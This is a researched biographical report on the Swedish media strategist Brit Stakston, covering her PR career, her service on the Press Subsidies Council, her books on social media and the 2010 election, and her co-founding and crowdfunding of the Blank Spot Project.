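# Brit Stakston: career in media strategy, the Blank Spot Project, and writing on digital media, democracy and AI

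## Career at JMW Kommunikation, Stakston PR and in public roles

Brit Stakston (born 1961 in Graz, Austria) is a Swedish-Norwegian media strategist, writer and public speaker. She worked as a consultant at the Stockholm PR agency JMW Kommunikation and started her own agency, Stakston PR, in 2014. A year later, she and the journalist Martin Schibbye founded the Blank Spot Project, a reader-funded site for foreign reporting. She has also written books on social media, and for some years she sat on the state council that distributes Sweden's newspaper subsidies.

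Few sources cover Stakston's early career. According to the short biography on her website, she has spent more than three decades analysing how digital development shapes societies and media. The agency directory online.pr, in its *Stakston* profile, lists over two decades of experience in communications by 2014. Both figures suggest she started in the first half of the 1990s or earlier, but neither source names her employer at the time. The earliest dated evidence is from October 2008, when she was already at JMW.

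### The consultant at JMW

*Social media is a possibility to grow during recession* (2008), an article Stakston wrote with the advertising planner Niclas Strandh, gives her title in the byline as "Communications Consultant JMW Communication". Cannes Lions' speaker and jury biography *Björn Mellstrand* says that Mellstrand, a PR adviser, founded JMW in 2003, and the online.pr directory entry *JMW Kommunikation* gives the same year. No reliable source credits Stakston with leading the agency, so this report calls her a consultant, though she may have held a more senior post later. The dates she joined and left JMW are unknown, but the launch of her own firm in 2014 suggests she had left by then.

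The article is the best evidence of what social media consultants were selling in 2008. Stakston posted the English version on 12 October, four weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. The Swedish original had appeared the week before in Dagens Media, a trade paper for media and advertising. Strandh worked at a different firm, the advertising agency Heimer & Company, so the two were jointly promoting a new line of business rather than one agency.

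Stakston and Strandh argue that a company can grow during a recession if it moves more of its marketing budget into social media. They expect customers, both households and firms buying from other firms, to think longer before a purchase and discuss it more with each other when money is short. They see social media as this kind of discussion. A company that joins in openly can support customers while they decide, and it may find its "brand advocates", the customers who recommend a product to others unprompted.

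Stakston and Strandh also expect marketing chiefs to look for cheaper channels in a downturn, weighing online video against television advertising and social networks against print. They cite Mark Baynes, then marketing chief at the cereal maker Kellogg's, who had told Advertising Age that digital advertising gave more than twice the return of television. Kellogg's planned to cut its TV spots by 10–20% in the coming year. Stakston and Strandh acknowledge that social media takes up a lot of working time, but they suggest giving the work to marketers left with too little to do after budget cuts. Dismissing these employees would be expensive, and if they stayed on to talk with customers, the company would come out of the recession with staff who already knew the medium.

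They also recommend social media for crisis management, because blogs, wikis and online video spread new facts quickly and cheaply, and a company blog can reach employees, journalists and other interested parties at the same time. They advise companies to monitor employees' own blogs, which employers had not had to deal with in earlier recessions, for early signs of damage to the company's reputation. By their figures, only 7–8% of Swedish companies had a blog, in a country with 220,000 blogs, which left consultants a large potential market.

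The main statistic comes from the marketing company Epsilon, which interviewed 175 leading American marketing chiefs in August 2008. Of these, 63% said they would spend more on interactive and digital channels, and 54% expected to spend less on traditional marketing. This is fairly thin support for the thesis, because the executives were reporting plans, and they did so before the worst of the financial crisis. "Digital" also includes channels such as banner advertising and e-mail, which have nothing to do with conversation between customers. The Kellogg's example has the same weakness, since it concerns paid advertising at a single company. The article gives no example of a firm that grew in a downturn because of social media, and both authors earned their living by advising on the subject.

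The more interesting claim is that a company is only a partner in its own brand, since employees, customers, critics and competitors do as much to form its image. On this view, brand managers should stop trying to control everything said in the brand's name. This argument doesn't depend on the recession, and it holds up better than the budget advice.

Near the end, Stakston and Strandh concede that companies in a recession will not begin long-term work in social media, which weakens their headline considerably: "There is absolutely no time to wait for the ROI" (the return on investment). They therefore recommend small, cheap trials with clear goals and measurable results, which a marketing chief can use to argue for the next budget. That is sensible advice, though a small trial is far from growth through a recession. In February 2018, two Swedish blogs listed the piece among their references,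 one of them in a post with the title of a course assignment.

### Recognition, 2009–2011

Within a year of the article, Stakston was appearing on lists of influential people. In 2009 and 2010 she was listed among the most prominent media names of Almedalen Week, the yearly political gathering in Visby, on the island of Gotland. Sweden's party leaders give speeches there, while lobbyists, agencies, journalists and interest groups hold seminars and seek one another's attention. Tidningsutgivarna, the newspaper publishers' association, announced the 2010 result. Stakston was one of several names on the list, and its top title, "media power factor of the week", went to "Bordellen i Almedalen" (the brothel in Almedalen).

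Computer Sweden, an IT trade newspaper, listed her among the 50 most powerful women in Swedish IT in 2010 and 2011. This is a little surprising for someone whose known job title was in communications, and it suggests that the IT industry had come to see social media as part of its own field. Such lists are evidence of reputation within the trade, but they don't measure whether the clients' campaigns worked.

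### Stakston PR

Stakston founded her own agency in 2014. Very little independent information about it exists. The directory online.pr lists it as having one to ten employees and describes it as closer to a digital think tank than to a traditional PR firm, but the agency has never claimed the profile, and the directory puts JMW in the same size band. The think tank description at least fits Stakston's website, where she offers her services as a lecturer and strategist on digitalisation, democracy and communication.

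From 2015 Stakston divided her time between the agency and Blank Spot. She was still running the site in 2023. Her *Poddintervju med Brit Stakston om PR-succén med Cards of Qatar* (2023) reproduces a podcast announcement in which FT Strategies, the consulting arm of the Financial Times, introduces her as "CEO & Co-Founder".

### The Press Subsidies Council

Stakston's best-documented public appointment is to the Press Subsidies Council (Presstödsnämnden). She mentions it alongside her post at Blank Spot in the author's note to *Crowdfunding for media*, her article for the Nordic media research centre Nordicom.

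The council's task is to protect diversity in the daily newspaper market (Presstödsnämnden, *Protokoll 1/2015*, 2015), and it does so by deciding which papers get public money. Operating support goes towards a paper's running costs. Distribution support pays a paper for each subscribed copy it sends out in delivery rounds shared with its competitors. In April 2016 the government added development support for printed general newspapers. To qualify for general operating support in 2015, a paper had to produce at least 55% of its editorial content itself, have at least 1,500 subscribed copies, and reach no more than 30% of the households in its area. This last limit steers the money away from dominant local papers. The support could cover up to 40% of operating costs for a paper with three or more issues a week, and up to 75% for the smaller ones.

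Most of the sums follow from a formula. In 2016 the more frequent papers received 300,000 kronor for every thousand copies a week, up to 30,000 copies, and lower rates above that. Världen Idag, a Christian paper with three issues a week and a circulation of 5,618, had a weekly volume of about 16,900 copies and received 5.07 million kronor. Weekly papers get fixed amounts that rise in steps with circulation. The socialist Flamman and the far-right Nya Tider, with a little over 3,000 copies each, both received 2.91 million kronor for 2016. This system keeps political preference out of the calculation, but a few copies can make a large difference. In the preliminary decisions for 2017 the weekly Tempus, with 1,990 copies, got 1,763,000 kronor, and would have got 588,000 more with another ten copies.

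Stakston joined the council just after a reorganisation. The government's *Uppdrag till Presstödsnämnden att förbereda överföring av uppgifter* (2015) instructed the council to prepare to close as a separate agency by 30 June 2015 and hand its tasks to the broadcasting authority. The council continued within that authority as a decision-making body whose members the government appoints.

The exact date of her appointment is uncertain. Kulturdepartementet's *Ärendeförteckning regeringssammanträde 2015-12-17* (2015), the culture ministry's agenda for a cabinet meeting, lists the appointment of council members but gives no names. *Protokoll 1/2016* (2016), from Myndigheten för press, radio och tv, the Swedish Press and Broadcasting Authority, does not list Stakston among those present on 10 February 2016. Her earliest documented meeting was on 13 April, when she attended only the opening items.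 She may have been appointed in December and missed one meeting, or she may have been appointed later.

She attended again in June, September and December 2016. In June the council decided how to apply the subsidy rules to digital newspapers, a question close to her own field. In September it set the final 2016 operating support for most papers, including 45 million kronor for Svenska Dagbladet, one of the two big Stockholm morning papers. Blank Spot, the news company Stakston was running while she sat on the council, is not among the recipients listed.

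Minutes of this kind seldom show what individual members thought. They come closest to showing Stakston's view in the case of Alingsås Tidning, a local paper that had applied for support despite the 30% limit. A new rule allowed an exemption where geography or population made the household figure an obviously misleading measure of a paper's competitive strength. The council turned the paper down in February 2016, before Stakston's first documented meeting, and three members objected that the majority read "obviously" so strictly that the exemption might never apply to anyone. In December, the council also refused the paper's application for 2017, and five of the thirteen people present registered dissent. Stakston was present for the item and did not dissent, so she presumably accepted the refusal, though her reasons are unknown.

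Her attendance then became patchier. She attended for one item on 15 February 2017, when the council rejected an application from Uddevalla-Posten, according to the *Protokoll 1/2017* (2017) of Myndigheten för press, radio och tv, and she was absent on 13 September and 18 October that year. The 2018 minutes, beginning with the *Protokoll vid sammanträde onsdagen den 14 februari 2018* (2018) of Myndigheten för press, radio och tv, list her at four of the six meetings, in April, June, October and December. Much of the business that year concerned development support. In April the council ruled on applications from papers as different in size as Svenska Dagbladet and Kungälvs-Posten. In October she stayed for only the first seven of some forty items and missed nearly all the grant decisions.

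Stakston's last documented attendance was at the meeting of 5 December 2018. By then the government had renamed the body. Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (2010:1062)* (2018), an ordinance in force from 1 January 2019, calls it the Media Subsidies Council (Mediestödsnämnden) and gives it a chair, a vice chair and up to twelve other members. It is unclear when Stakston left, but the early 2024 minutes from Mediemyndigheten (2024), the agency that now houses the council, do not list her among those present.

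## The 2010 election and the books on social media

Stakston wrote *Politik 2.0 – Konsten att använda sociala medier* (Politics 2.0: The Art of Using Social Media) to teach Swedish politicians how to use social media. It came out in 2010, ahead of the parliamentary election on 19 September. She was then a consultant at JMW, and her 2008 advice to companies about joining their customers' conversations applied easily to parties and voters.

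Before the 2010 election, Per Schlingmann, party secretary of the Moderates, the largest party in the governing centre-right Alliance, promised in a speech that the web would be the hub of the campaign. Hans Kullin reported the speech on his media blog, in the post *Free webcast about Cisco social media case*. Jakob Svensson (2012), in *Negotiating the Political Self on Social Media Platforms*, calls the election the first in Sweden in which parties and politicians used social media to a large extent. He followed a Liberal member of parliament who campaigned online with guidance from a local communications agency, so there was a market for consultants.

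### What "Politik 2.0" promised

Stakston gathered many contributors for the 240-page book. Victor Galaz, a researcher at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, reviewed it for the Swedish political science journal Statsvetenskaplig Tidskrift. *På jakt efter den digitala demokratins mekanismer* (In search of the mechanisms of digital democracy), his review, describes three parts. The first is a 70-page handbook on why social media can and should play a role in politics. The second consists of short essays about the future, on subjects such as access to official records and local news. In the third, 16 politicians describe how they use social media in their work. The contributors came from across the party system and included Göran Hägglund of the Christian Democrats, Ali Esbati of the Left Party, Fredrick Federley of the Centre Party and Gun Svensson of the Pirate Party.

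Despite this variety, Galaz finds that the contributors agree that Swedish democracy needs renewal and that social media are the best tool for it. He also finds that Stakston's own text and several others warn politicians that voters are online and want dialogue and quick answers, and that politicians who fail to understand this will lose power as the digital revolution advances. The practical advice follows from this warning, which also serves a consultant's commercial interests because anyone who believes it will want help.

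### Galaz's objections

Galaz thought the book was an ambitious overview of how Swedish politicians and commentators saw social media, and well worth reading, but that it would disappoint readers who wanted a deeper discussion of digital democracy. He complained that the contributors too often settle for slogans, calling the internet a "fresh start for democracy", the great "equaliser" and a "sledgehammer" that knocks down pyramids.

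He also asks what "politics" means in the title. He finds that it mainly means the conversation between elected politicians and voters, and the parties' internal selection of candidates. Public agencies, interest groups, lobbyists and experts hardly appear, though new information technology also changes how they deal with each other.

A few essays do look further, but Galaz thinks they stop too soon. Joakim Jardenberg wants to update the Swedish principle of public access to official documents, and compares Sweden's weather service, SMHI, with its Norwegian counterpart, Yr. Galaz likes the subject but asks who would use the extra information, and how it would improve decisions instead of causing overload. Anders Mildner and Emma Marie Andersson touch on "adhocracies", flexible groups that organise themselves online to mobilise people and make decisions. Galaz asks where these groups are in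 Swedish politics, how they work with parties and the state, and which ideal of democracy makes their kind of participation desirable.

Galaz uses the "mechanisms" of digital democracy to mean the processes that help a renewed democratic dialogue emerge. Political work begins with an inflow of opinion through microblogs, pressure from groups organised online, and people and money through channels such as crowdfunding, which Stakston herself turned to five years later. Somebody then has to set an agenda, take a decision and carry it out. Most of *Politik 2.0* concerns the inflow. Galaz thinks it unhelpful to call for more of it without discussing how politicians should value the information, combine it and feed it into decisions, because the likely result is a mass of material that nobody can use.

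The most important problems here are how politicians can sift valuable information from the noise of blog debates and Twitter feeds, and how to design online participation so that special interests, expert groups or trolls don't hijack it. Galaz takes both from the Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon. He adds that research on collective intelligence (large-scale problem-solving coordinated online) shows that the method for combining people's contributions matters a great deal. The obstacles that recur in the book are trolls, lack of time and stress, which are much easier to describe and probably easier to fix.

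Galaz's Swedish example dates from late February 2010, when Peter Eriksson of the Green Party gave a radio interview about the party's changed position on the EU's Data Retention Directive, which required the storage of telephone and internet traffic data. Critics quickly launched a campaign with YouTube clips, a wiki and Twitter, and the party later changed or clarified its position. Galaz is less interested in the campaign as an example of participation than in how a party should weigh such pressure. A fast campaign is good evidence that some people are angry and well organised, but poor evidence of how many voters agree with them.

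Galaz also describes a darker future, which he considers just as plausible as the hopeful one, in which politics is absorbed in scandals and the digital elite is uniform. He draws on Matthew Hindman's *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009), a study of American political blogs. Hindman found that the leading bloggers were highly educated and ethnically homogeneous. Top blogs also attract more visits, which strengthens their position further. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the internet is an equaliser. Galaz acknowledges that Hindman's methods had drawn strong criticism, and concludes that political scientists know very little about the subject.

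The book's best defence is that it is a handbook, and Galaz concedes that his criticism may look unfair for that reason. This justifies its limited scope, since a guide that helps politicians answer voters does not need to explain how public agencies handle information. But the contributors promised to renew democracy, so they needed to show how an answered comment leads to a different decision. By Galaz's account, they never do. Hindman's finding also weakens the practical advice, because a newcomer could follow it faithfully and still have almost no readers. Stakston later came closer to this view, and by 2013 she was warning that new players online would hold on to their power just as the old ones had.

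### The verdict after the vote

In the election the Alliance stayed in government but fell two seats short of a majority, and the anti-immigration Sweden Democrats entered parliament for the first time. Later that year Stakston took part in a panel at Internetdagarna, a Swedish internet conference. Her slides, *Sociala medier i valrörelsen 2010*, open with "Nej" (no), followed by "Fourth time lucky?" and then a slide asking whether this was how things were supposed to turn out. She presumably meant that social media had once more failed to decide an election. About a year later, Kullin made the same point in *The Swedish Liberal Party leaves Twitter*, writing that people had "once again" expected social media to have a strong influence on opinion and that the real effects were still unclear.

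Her judgements on the separate channels read like headlines for a talk, and the support for them is uneven. Her judgement on party apps rests on one example, the Alliance's iPhone app, and she relies on the app's own text to make her point. The Alliance wanted the app to "listen more than talk", but it also disclaimed responsibility for every message and sentence the app produced. The example works well as a joke about parties that had learned the vocabulary of dialogue, but it doesn't show how many people used the app or whether other parties did better.

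Stakston called Facebook "a missed opportunity" and said the same of discussion forums. Her only argument on the Facebook slide, given without supporting figures, is that "the personal connection wins", which sounds like a criticism of parties that used their pages as noticeboards. She was equally blunt about Almedalen Week, saying it had been "stone dead" there, although she was listed among the event's prominent media names that same summer.

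Stakston is more positive about Twitter. She describes a move "from trivialisation to influence" and says that the hashtag "lit the campfire again", probably meaning that it gathered people around one event, as television used to. Yet on a later slide she asks, without answering, whether the politicians who tweeted played any role. Anders Olof Larsson, a fellow panellist from Uppsala University, sorted online campaigning into informing, involving and mobilising in his slides for *Sociala medier i valrörelsen 2010*. Between January and September the figure for informing rose from 55% to 63%, for involving from 46% to 59%, and for mobilising from 34% to 52%. Larsson doesn't specify what these are percentages of, and they seem to describe what campaigners did rather than how voters responded. He also lists nine Twitter accounts, including those of two students and a satirical one about the Sweden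 Democrats. Only two of the nine have a party label. If these were prominent voices on Twitter, most of the influence Stakston saw may have come from outside the parties.

Stakston gives the most evidence on blogs. She asks whether the blogosphere had become a "fourth estate" (Swedes call the press the third). Her main example is "Sveket" (The Betrayal), a blog post that went viral in the last week of the campaign. She connects it with the dispute over sickness insurance and calls it topical, moving and extremely well written. People read it 100,000 times in the first few days and left more than 3,000 comments. About 570 bloggers wrote about it, and Facebook users shared the original 38,503 times.

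Stakston then multiplies the shares by 130, presumably an average number of Facebook friends, and gets 5,005,390, more than half the population of Sweden. This is far too high as an estimate of readers, because friends overlap and most of them never see a given post. She seems to have known this, since the next line reduces the total to about 25,000, or half a percent. Even so, the shares show that ordinary users could spread a political message widely on Facebook.

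Stakston asks on one slide whether the post cost the Alliance its majority, and on another she says only that "Sveket" "almost" became the x-factor. Other sources give little support for a stronger claim. Kent Asp's study of the media in the election, *Mediernas prestationer och betydelse*, shows that voters named jobs, health care, schools and the economy as the most important issues for their choice of party, the same four that had dominated since 1998. Rolf van den Brink, in a December 2010 report for the free-market think tank Timbro, *PR politikerna amatörmedia och Almedalsandan*, found that the people already most interested in politics were the heaviest users of social media, and that the media as a whole did not decide the result. Stakston was still right to leave the question open, because the Alliance was only two seats short, so a small shift could have mattered, and a ranking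 of voters' main issues would not detect it.

### Slow parties and fast opponents

A few days after the vote, she had criticised the parties more fully in a blog post, *Kära partier: försvinn inte från nätet nu* (2010) (Dear parties: don't disappear from the net now). She described established parties that let hours pass before they commented on anything. Staff worked out who should answer which question, and their instinct was to ask "must we reply?" rather than to take part. She wrote that "panic" was the mildest word for the reaction when "Sveket" spread.

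The Sweden Democrats, by contrast, were always present. Stakston pointed to a comment that a reader named Erik had left under one of her own posts within minutes. She said that such comments were not always abusive, and that they were effective because they came quickly. Most people who visit a comment section only read. If one party's supporters always answer and the other parties never do, these readers see a single perspective, which may come to seem normal over time. This is much closer to the kind of mechanism Galaz had asked for than the slogans he quoted from *Politik 2.0*, though it would disappoint anyone who hoped that social media would renew democracy.

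Some of her evidence is good. She had spoken with politicians, officials or social media editors in all the parties, and they had told her how difficult the internal process was. She also quoted the blogger Nikke Lindqvist, who had checked the party websites at half past ten on the morning after the election and found no post-election news on any of them. The claim about the Sweden Democrats is weaker. One quick comment from a supporter doesn't prove that the party had a strategy, and its press chief, Mattias Karlsson, gave a different explanation in the newspaper Expressen. He thought the party's sympathisers looked for information online because they distrusted the mainstream media, which would mean that the audience's enthusiasm mattered more than the party's skill.

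One reader of the post, apparently active in an established party, agreed that the parties had neglected comment sections and forums such as Flashback, but blamed lack of time rather than ignorance. Stakston mainly feared that the other parties would go quiet between elections while the Sweden Democrats continued their work online. She cited a report that the Sweden Democrats would receive 300 million kronor in party support and planned to spend some of it on this work. Her fear had some basis, since Kullin reported a year later that the Liberal Party was leaving Twitter, apparently because following the discussion took too much work.

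A harder problem is that the phrase "missed opportunity" assumes voters were waiting for the parties to talk to them. Annika Bergström (2011), in *Social media in campaigning*, analysed answers from an online survey panel and concluded that Swedes seemed reluctant to go online for politics, despite their heavy internet use. Better staffing would not have overcome this reluctance. Stakston's case is strongest for moments when many people were already discussing politics, as with "Sveket", and the parties did not know how to respond.

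Her last slide lists five pessimistic answers to the question of whether politics was ready for new ways of working. According to these answers, the parties had too few people for a dialogue with citizens, and the wrong ones. Many colleagues were said to see social media as pure marketing, and most politicians to have distanced themselves from citizens. Another answer was that politics was not ready yet, especially if the work was to go through "some social media editors". Two of the four panellists had been social media editors, for the Social Democrats and the Centre Party. The slide doesn't show who gave the answers, so they may be the panel's views as much as Stakston's.

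### "Gilla!"

The second book, *Gilla! Dela engagemang, passion och idéer via sociala medier* (Like! Share commitment, passion and ideas through social media), is not about elections. Its title comes from the Swedish name of Facebook's "Like" button. The Stockholm publisher Idealistas issued the second edition in 2011. It has 160 illustrated pages, a third fewer than *Politik 2.0*, and the catalogue of Sweden's music and theatre library lists Stakston as its only author.

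The subtitle suggests that she wrote it for people with a cause or an idea to spread, such as volunteers and campaigners, whereas the first book had addressed politicians who needed votes. It also emphasises sharing, which fits her remark that the personal connection wins on Facebook. The second edition, so soon after the election, suggests some demand. The book appears to have been her last, and she later wrote about digital media in articles and blog posts.

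## Founding and financing the Blank Spot Project

Stakston founded the Blank Spot Project with Martin Schibbye, a journalist known for being held captive in Ethiopia while working on a report he never got to write. On 1 July 2011 the Ethiopian authorities arrested him and his colleague Johan Persson in Ogaden, a restricted region where the two were investigating a Swedish oil company suspected of human rights violations. Schibbye spent 438 days in captivity. He told Evans (2015), in *Investigative team hope to launch ‘for the price of a bulletproof vest’*, that a fellow prisoner whispered to him as he left, "Tell the world what you have seen". Stakston praised Schibbye and Persson in a retrospective on 2012, more than two years before the site existed.

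Back in Sweden, Schibbye found that editors could no longer pay for the foreign reporting he wanted to do. He said newsrooms cut foreign reporters first because they are expensive. He and a few colleagues decided to ignore the crisis and offer their work directly to readers.

One of these colleagues was Nils Resare, an investigative journalist. Another was Martin Edström, a photographer who had made a 360-degree report from Zaatari, a refugee camp in Jordan, though it is unclear whether he counted as a founder. Stakston, who came from PR, became chief executive, and Schibbye became editor-in-chief. No detailed account of her daily work exists, but she presumably handled budgets, marketing and customer records, which she later emphasized in her advice to other media founders.

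### What counted as a blank spot

Schibbye and Resare had somewhat different ideas of what the site should cover. Schibbye had in mind neglected places and slow changes. He mentioned India and the rest of South Asia, where world-changing developments happen too gradually to make the news. He also described a colleague who had spent six months in Juba, the capital of South Sudan, and planned to stay for another six, while other reporters flew in for three or four days and knew on arrival which story they would air. In Thailand, he said, the media produced travel pieces and articles on the tenth anniversary of the tsunami, but did not properly cover politics after the coup of May 2014.

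Resare was more interested in examining what Swedish companies, authorities and organisations did in developing countries and in countries with weak legal systems. In *Sweden needs a new investigative foreign journalism*, Resare (2015) asks who will find out whether Swedish democracy projects in Congo do any good, or whether Swedish arms exporters pay bribes in Brazil. The site would work with investigative journalists in Russia, the Balkans, Iraq and several African states, and publish their work too.

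Resare's best argument comes from Gunnar Stetler, then head of Sweden's national anti-corruption unit. According to Stetler, Swedish companies that pay bribes in countries with weak legal systems run almost no risk of exposure, and the few cases that come to light nearly always start with whistleblowers or journalists. If that is right, fewer foreign reporters means fewer bribery cases exposed, which is a more concrete loss than a public less informed about the world. But Resare was writing to launch his own site, and he gives no figures for the decline in Swedish foreign reporting.

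The first reports, from Peru, Burma and Thailand, appeared at the end of September 2015, about seven months after the campaign. Kristiansson (2015), an editorial assistant at the Swedish site Mänsklig Säkerhet, reviewed them for the site in *Kvalitativ utrikesjournalistik på nätet* (Quality foreign journalism online). Two of the reports covered both neglected places and Swedish business. Resare wrote about the negotiations behind Thailand's purchase of the Swedish fighter jet Gripen. Carolina Jemsby and Edström reported from northern Burma on abuses connected with jade mining in the town of Hpakant, where the Swedish company Volvo sells excavators.

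The Gripen report prompted a formal parliamentary question within days. Stig Henriksson, a Left Party member of parliament, asked the defence minister, Peter Hultqvist, whether he had known that 37 Thai officers received scholarships to study in Sweden as part of the deal, and why this had been kept secret. Asking such a question takes a politician little effort, but it shows that a new site with no established readership could get a story into national politics.

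The Burma report was the more experimental of the two. Readers started at a roundabout and clicked arrows to move between places, with short texts, background sound and Jemsby's voice. Kristiansson called it revolutionary, though she found it confusing at first and thought a reader might click on the same thing several times. She was a journalism student who plainly wanted the project to succeed, so her praise is not strong evidence of its quality.

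### The campaign

The founders opened their crowdfunding campaign in February 2015 with a web broadcast from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. During the broadcast, they called freelancers in the field and asked which stories nobody was covering. They needed one million kronor. They set the membership price at roughly the cost of renting a bulletproof vest in Ukraine, which gave supporters some idea of what foreign reporting costs.

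Stakston says 2,300 people gave between SEK 10 and SEK 10,000 each, raising SEK 1.3 million in three weeks. She describes this as a Nordic crowdfunding record for the number of backers. The average contribution was about SEK 565, but the typical one was probably smaller, since a few large gifts would raise the average.

Other accounts give different figures. WAN-IFRA, the international association of news publishers, reported SEK 1.2 million from 3,000 people, which would be an average of only SEK 400. Stakston's figures are probably more reliable, because she ran the company and had the best access to its records. All the accounts agree that the campaign passed its target.

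Stakston was most interested by how clearly people in such campaigns wanted to pay for journalism, when most of the industry believed nobody would do so online. The campaign supports this only in part, because Schibbye was an unusually well-known reporter whose personal story explained why the site should exist, and few journalists could make the same appeal. Stakston says confidence in the founders determines whether people contribute.

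The campaign's SEK 1.3 million was also a small sum for a news organisation, enough to start the site but not to sustain it for long. About two years later the site had four full-time employees. Divided among four people for a year, the money would come to about SEK 27,000 a month each, before payroll taxes, travel, equipment and freelancers' fees.

### Members and closed groups

Blank Spot treated its backers as a kind of member. Schibbye disliked the usual routine, in which a reporter travels for a month, writes for a couple of weeks, publishes, hears "yay" or "boo" and moves on. He wanted readers to follow an assignment from the first day of planning and see the small stories that never reach the finished article. The founders also expected members to help, because on many subjects some would know more than the reporter.

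Most of this took place in closed Facebook groups, and some in face-to-face meetings. Stakston describes the journalist in these groups as both a discussion leader and a reporter, in equal measure. Members discussed ethical dilemmas in the reporting and learned the difference between an interview for background research and one meant to hold somebody to account. Each report also included its production cost. This was meant to educate readers, who seldom know how much journalism costs, but it also showed backers where their money had gone and gave them a reason to pay again.

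By about 2017, when the trade site Journalism.co.uk published *In Sweden, Blankspot aims to cover underreported stories while promoting trust*, the groups had grown well beyond the paying members and were open to interested members of the public. A group on Sweden's deportations of asylum seekers to Afghanistan had 8,000 people. Others dealt with Gambia, Eritrea and Swedish arms exports. Some were much less active, depending on how much the site published on the subject and whether it had reporters on location.

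This method suits reporting on asylum better than investigations of bribery. A group of 8,000 people may well include asylum seekers, volunteers and lawyers who can correct a reporter or suggest a source, but it could easily include somebody from a company under suspicion too. The reporters must therefore have kept part of their bribery investigations to themselves, so the promise to take readers along from the first day could never have fully applied to the investigations Resare had in mind.

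Stakston also had a political reason for involving readers. She argued that readers have to defend journalism, because when journalists do it, critics assume they are protecting their jobs and their privileged position. She compared the effect to a vaccine, since people who had seen how reporters work would react when somebody claimed that all journalists lie. This is plausible, but people who pay for foreign reporting or join a discussion group about it are probably already less hostile to journalists. The site's work in schools tested the idea better, because the pupils had not chosen the subject. After a pilot with one class, 20 classes were to follow a reporting trip, with lectures from Schibbye before and after.

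### Stakston's essay on crowdfunding

Stakston described what she had learned from the campaign in *Crowdfunding for media*, her essay for Nordicom. She was a member of the Press Subsidies Council when she wrote it, so it dates from December 2015 or later.

She sees crowdfunding as basically the sales revenue that newspapers have always had, because in both cases readers pay for journalism. Its advantage is speed, since founders can test an idea within weeks on an existing platform that handles the payments and brings its own visitors. Some platforms return the money if a project misses its target, which gives people an extra reason to contribute.

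Stakston advises founders to sell the mission rather than the individual report. She writes that many of Blank Spot's supporters paid because they thought independent investigative journalism was important, and that they might not read all of it. This is hard to reconcile with her comparison to sales revenue, because newspaper buyers normally want to read the paper, while people who pay for a mission are closer to donors. Evans made the same connection in 2015, calling the business model more familiar to charities than to news publishers. The difference affects renewals, because donors who feel that the cause has been launched can stop paying without losing anything.

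The campaign had used 15 channels to reach people, and Stakston regarded committed backers as a distribution network in their own right. Blank Spot held that information should be free, which made it easier for backers to share its work. Stakston was looking for other ways to use the members, and she was interested in De Correspondent, a Dutch site whose paying members could share articles from behind the paywall. Each shared article carried a note that the member had helped to pay for it.

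Much of Stakston's essay covers work that journalists would rather avoid. She warns that freelance experience is not always enough to run a media company. The founders need a business plan, budget forecasts and a clear division of roles, and they must care as much about developing the business model as the journalism. They also have to sell themselves, which many journalists dislike. The tax rules are partly unclear, since the money may count as a loan, a gift, an advance sale or sponsorship, each with different consequences. These demands probably explain why a group of reporters would want a PR consultant as chief executive.

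The section on managing members is the most practical. After a campaign, the company has to move thousands of people from the crowdfunding platform to its own customer system and make sure the platform doesn't keep charging them automatically when the year ends. In many cases it then has to recruit again the following year, because members must actively choose to stay, whereas ordinary subscriptions tend to continue until the customer cancels.

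Stakston's main claim is that crowdfunding's "Achilles heel is the re-recruitment phase". Latterly, an American storytelling site, closed after a successful Kickstarter campaign because it failed to find new subscribers, develop its product or market itself. Krautreporter, a German site, had trouble keeping its backers and was trying to survive by letting readers become part-owners through a cooperative. In Sweden, the journalist Eric Schüldt and the historian of ideas Per Johansson financed one podcast series successfully but failed with their next project. Stakston chose these cases to illustrate her point, so they don't show how often such projects fail. She recommends being open about what the money has paid for and planning for the problem from the start.

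### Did the backers come back?

Blank Spot did better than her examples, at least for the first few years. By about 2017 it had some 4,000 subscribers, who paid monthly or annually, compared with 2,300 backers in the original campaign. Schibbye said that 50,000 to 60,000 people read the site each month and that the number had risen steadily for half a year. If all the subscribers were among these readers, about one reader in 14 was paying, a respectable share for a site meant to be free to read.

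However, the total doesn't show how many of the original backers stayed. The site could have reached 4,000 subscribers by keeping nearly everyone from 2015 and adding some new people, or by losing most of the original backers and replacing them. Blank Spot was clearly worried about losing its backers. It published a one-off broadsheet newspaper of its first year's work to reward them and keep them on.

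Another 5,000 people donated to the Afghanistan project, more than subscribed to the site as a whole. This suggests that a single emotive subject could attract more people than a general promise to cover neglected places. Such support is less secure, because interest may fade when the subject leaves the news. It also does little for the countries that nobody in Sweden is arguing about, which were the places Schibbye had most wanted to cover. Stakston said the school project brought in funding too, so by this time the company was also earning money by teaching people about journalism.

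In 2021 Blankspot, as the site now calls itself, took part in a one-week programme for publishers run by the Google News Initiative and FT Strategies. Stakston later talked with the organisers about the site's "focus on building a sustainable digital revenue model", according to the podcast notes to FT Strategies' *Blankspot*. After at least six years she was evidently still working on the problem of finding a stable income, which she had described in the Nordicom essay. The site's survival shows that the problem was manageable, but without annual accounts or renewal rates it is impossible to say how close the company came to failing or how much of its income came from members.

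### Donors and influence

In the Nordicom essay, under the heading "Bought journalism?", Stakston asks whether a person who gives a large sum to a site funded by contributions can influence its content. She answers that editors need the same integrity towards donors as they already need towards media owners. She also argues that all financing should be open, that the publisher should belong to the independent editorial side, and that readers should learn the rules of press ethics so that they can judge for themselves.

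She adds that traditional media companies are in a poor position to complain, given their vague attitude to native advertising (ads made to look like editorial content). This is a fair criticism of the industry, but it doesn't reduce the risk posed by donors. The comparison with owners is a better argument, because a donor can only stop giving, while an owner can usually replace the editor.

Sven Hagströmer, a Swedish financier, gave Blank Spot what the site called a "miljondonation", which could mean about a million kronor or several million. Even one million would be more than three quarters of what 2,300 people had raised in the campaign. Losing one ordinary backer makes little difference to a site, but if it comes to rely on a donor of this size, its editors may avoid certain subjects without anybody asking them to.

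The donor's profession also made the gift a much harder test of Stakston's principles than one from someone with no business interests. Resare had promised to examine Swedish companies abroad, and a financier may well own shares in some of them.

Blank Spot met her first condition, at least in part, by announcing the donation under Hagströmer's name. Stakston included the announcement in the reading list at the end of her essay. There is no sign that Hagströmer tried to influence the reporting. Knowing who gave the money helps readers look for a conflict of interest, but to rule one out they would also need to know the conditions of the gift, which companies he had a stake in, and how the site had covered them. The second condition is harder to meet in a company this small. Stakston ran the business and Schibbye the journalism, which gave some separation, but both had founded the site and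 both depended on its survival.

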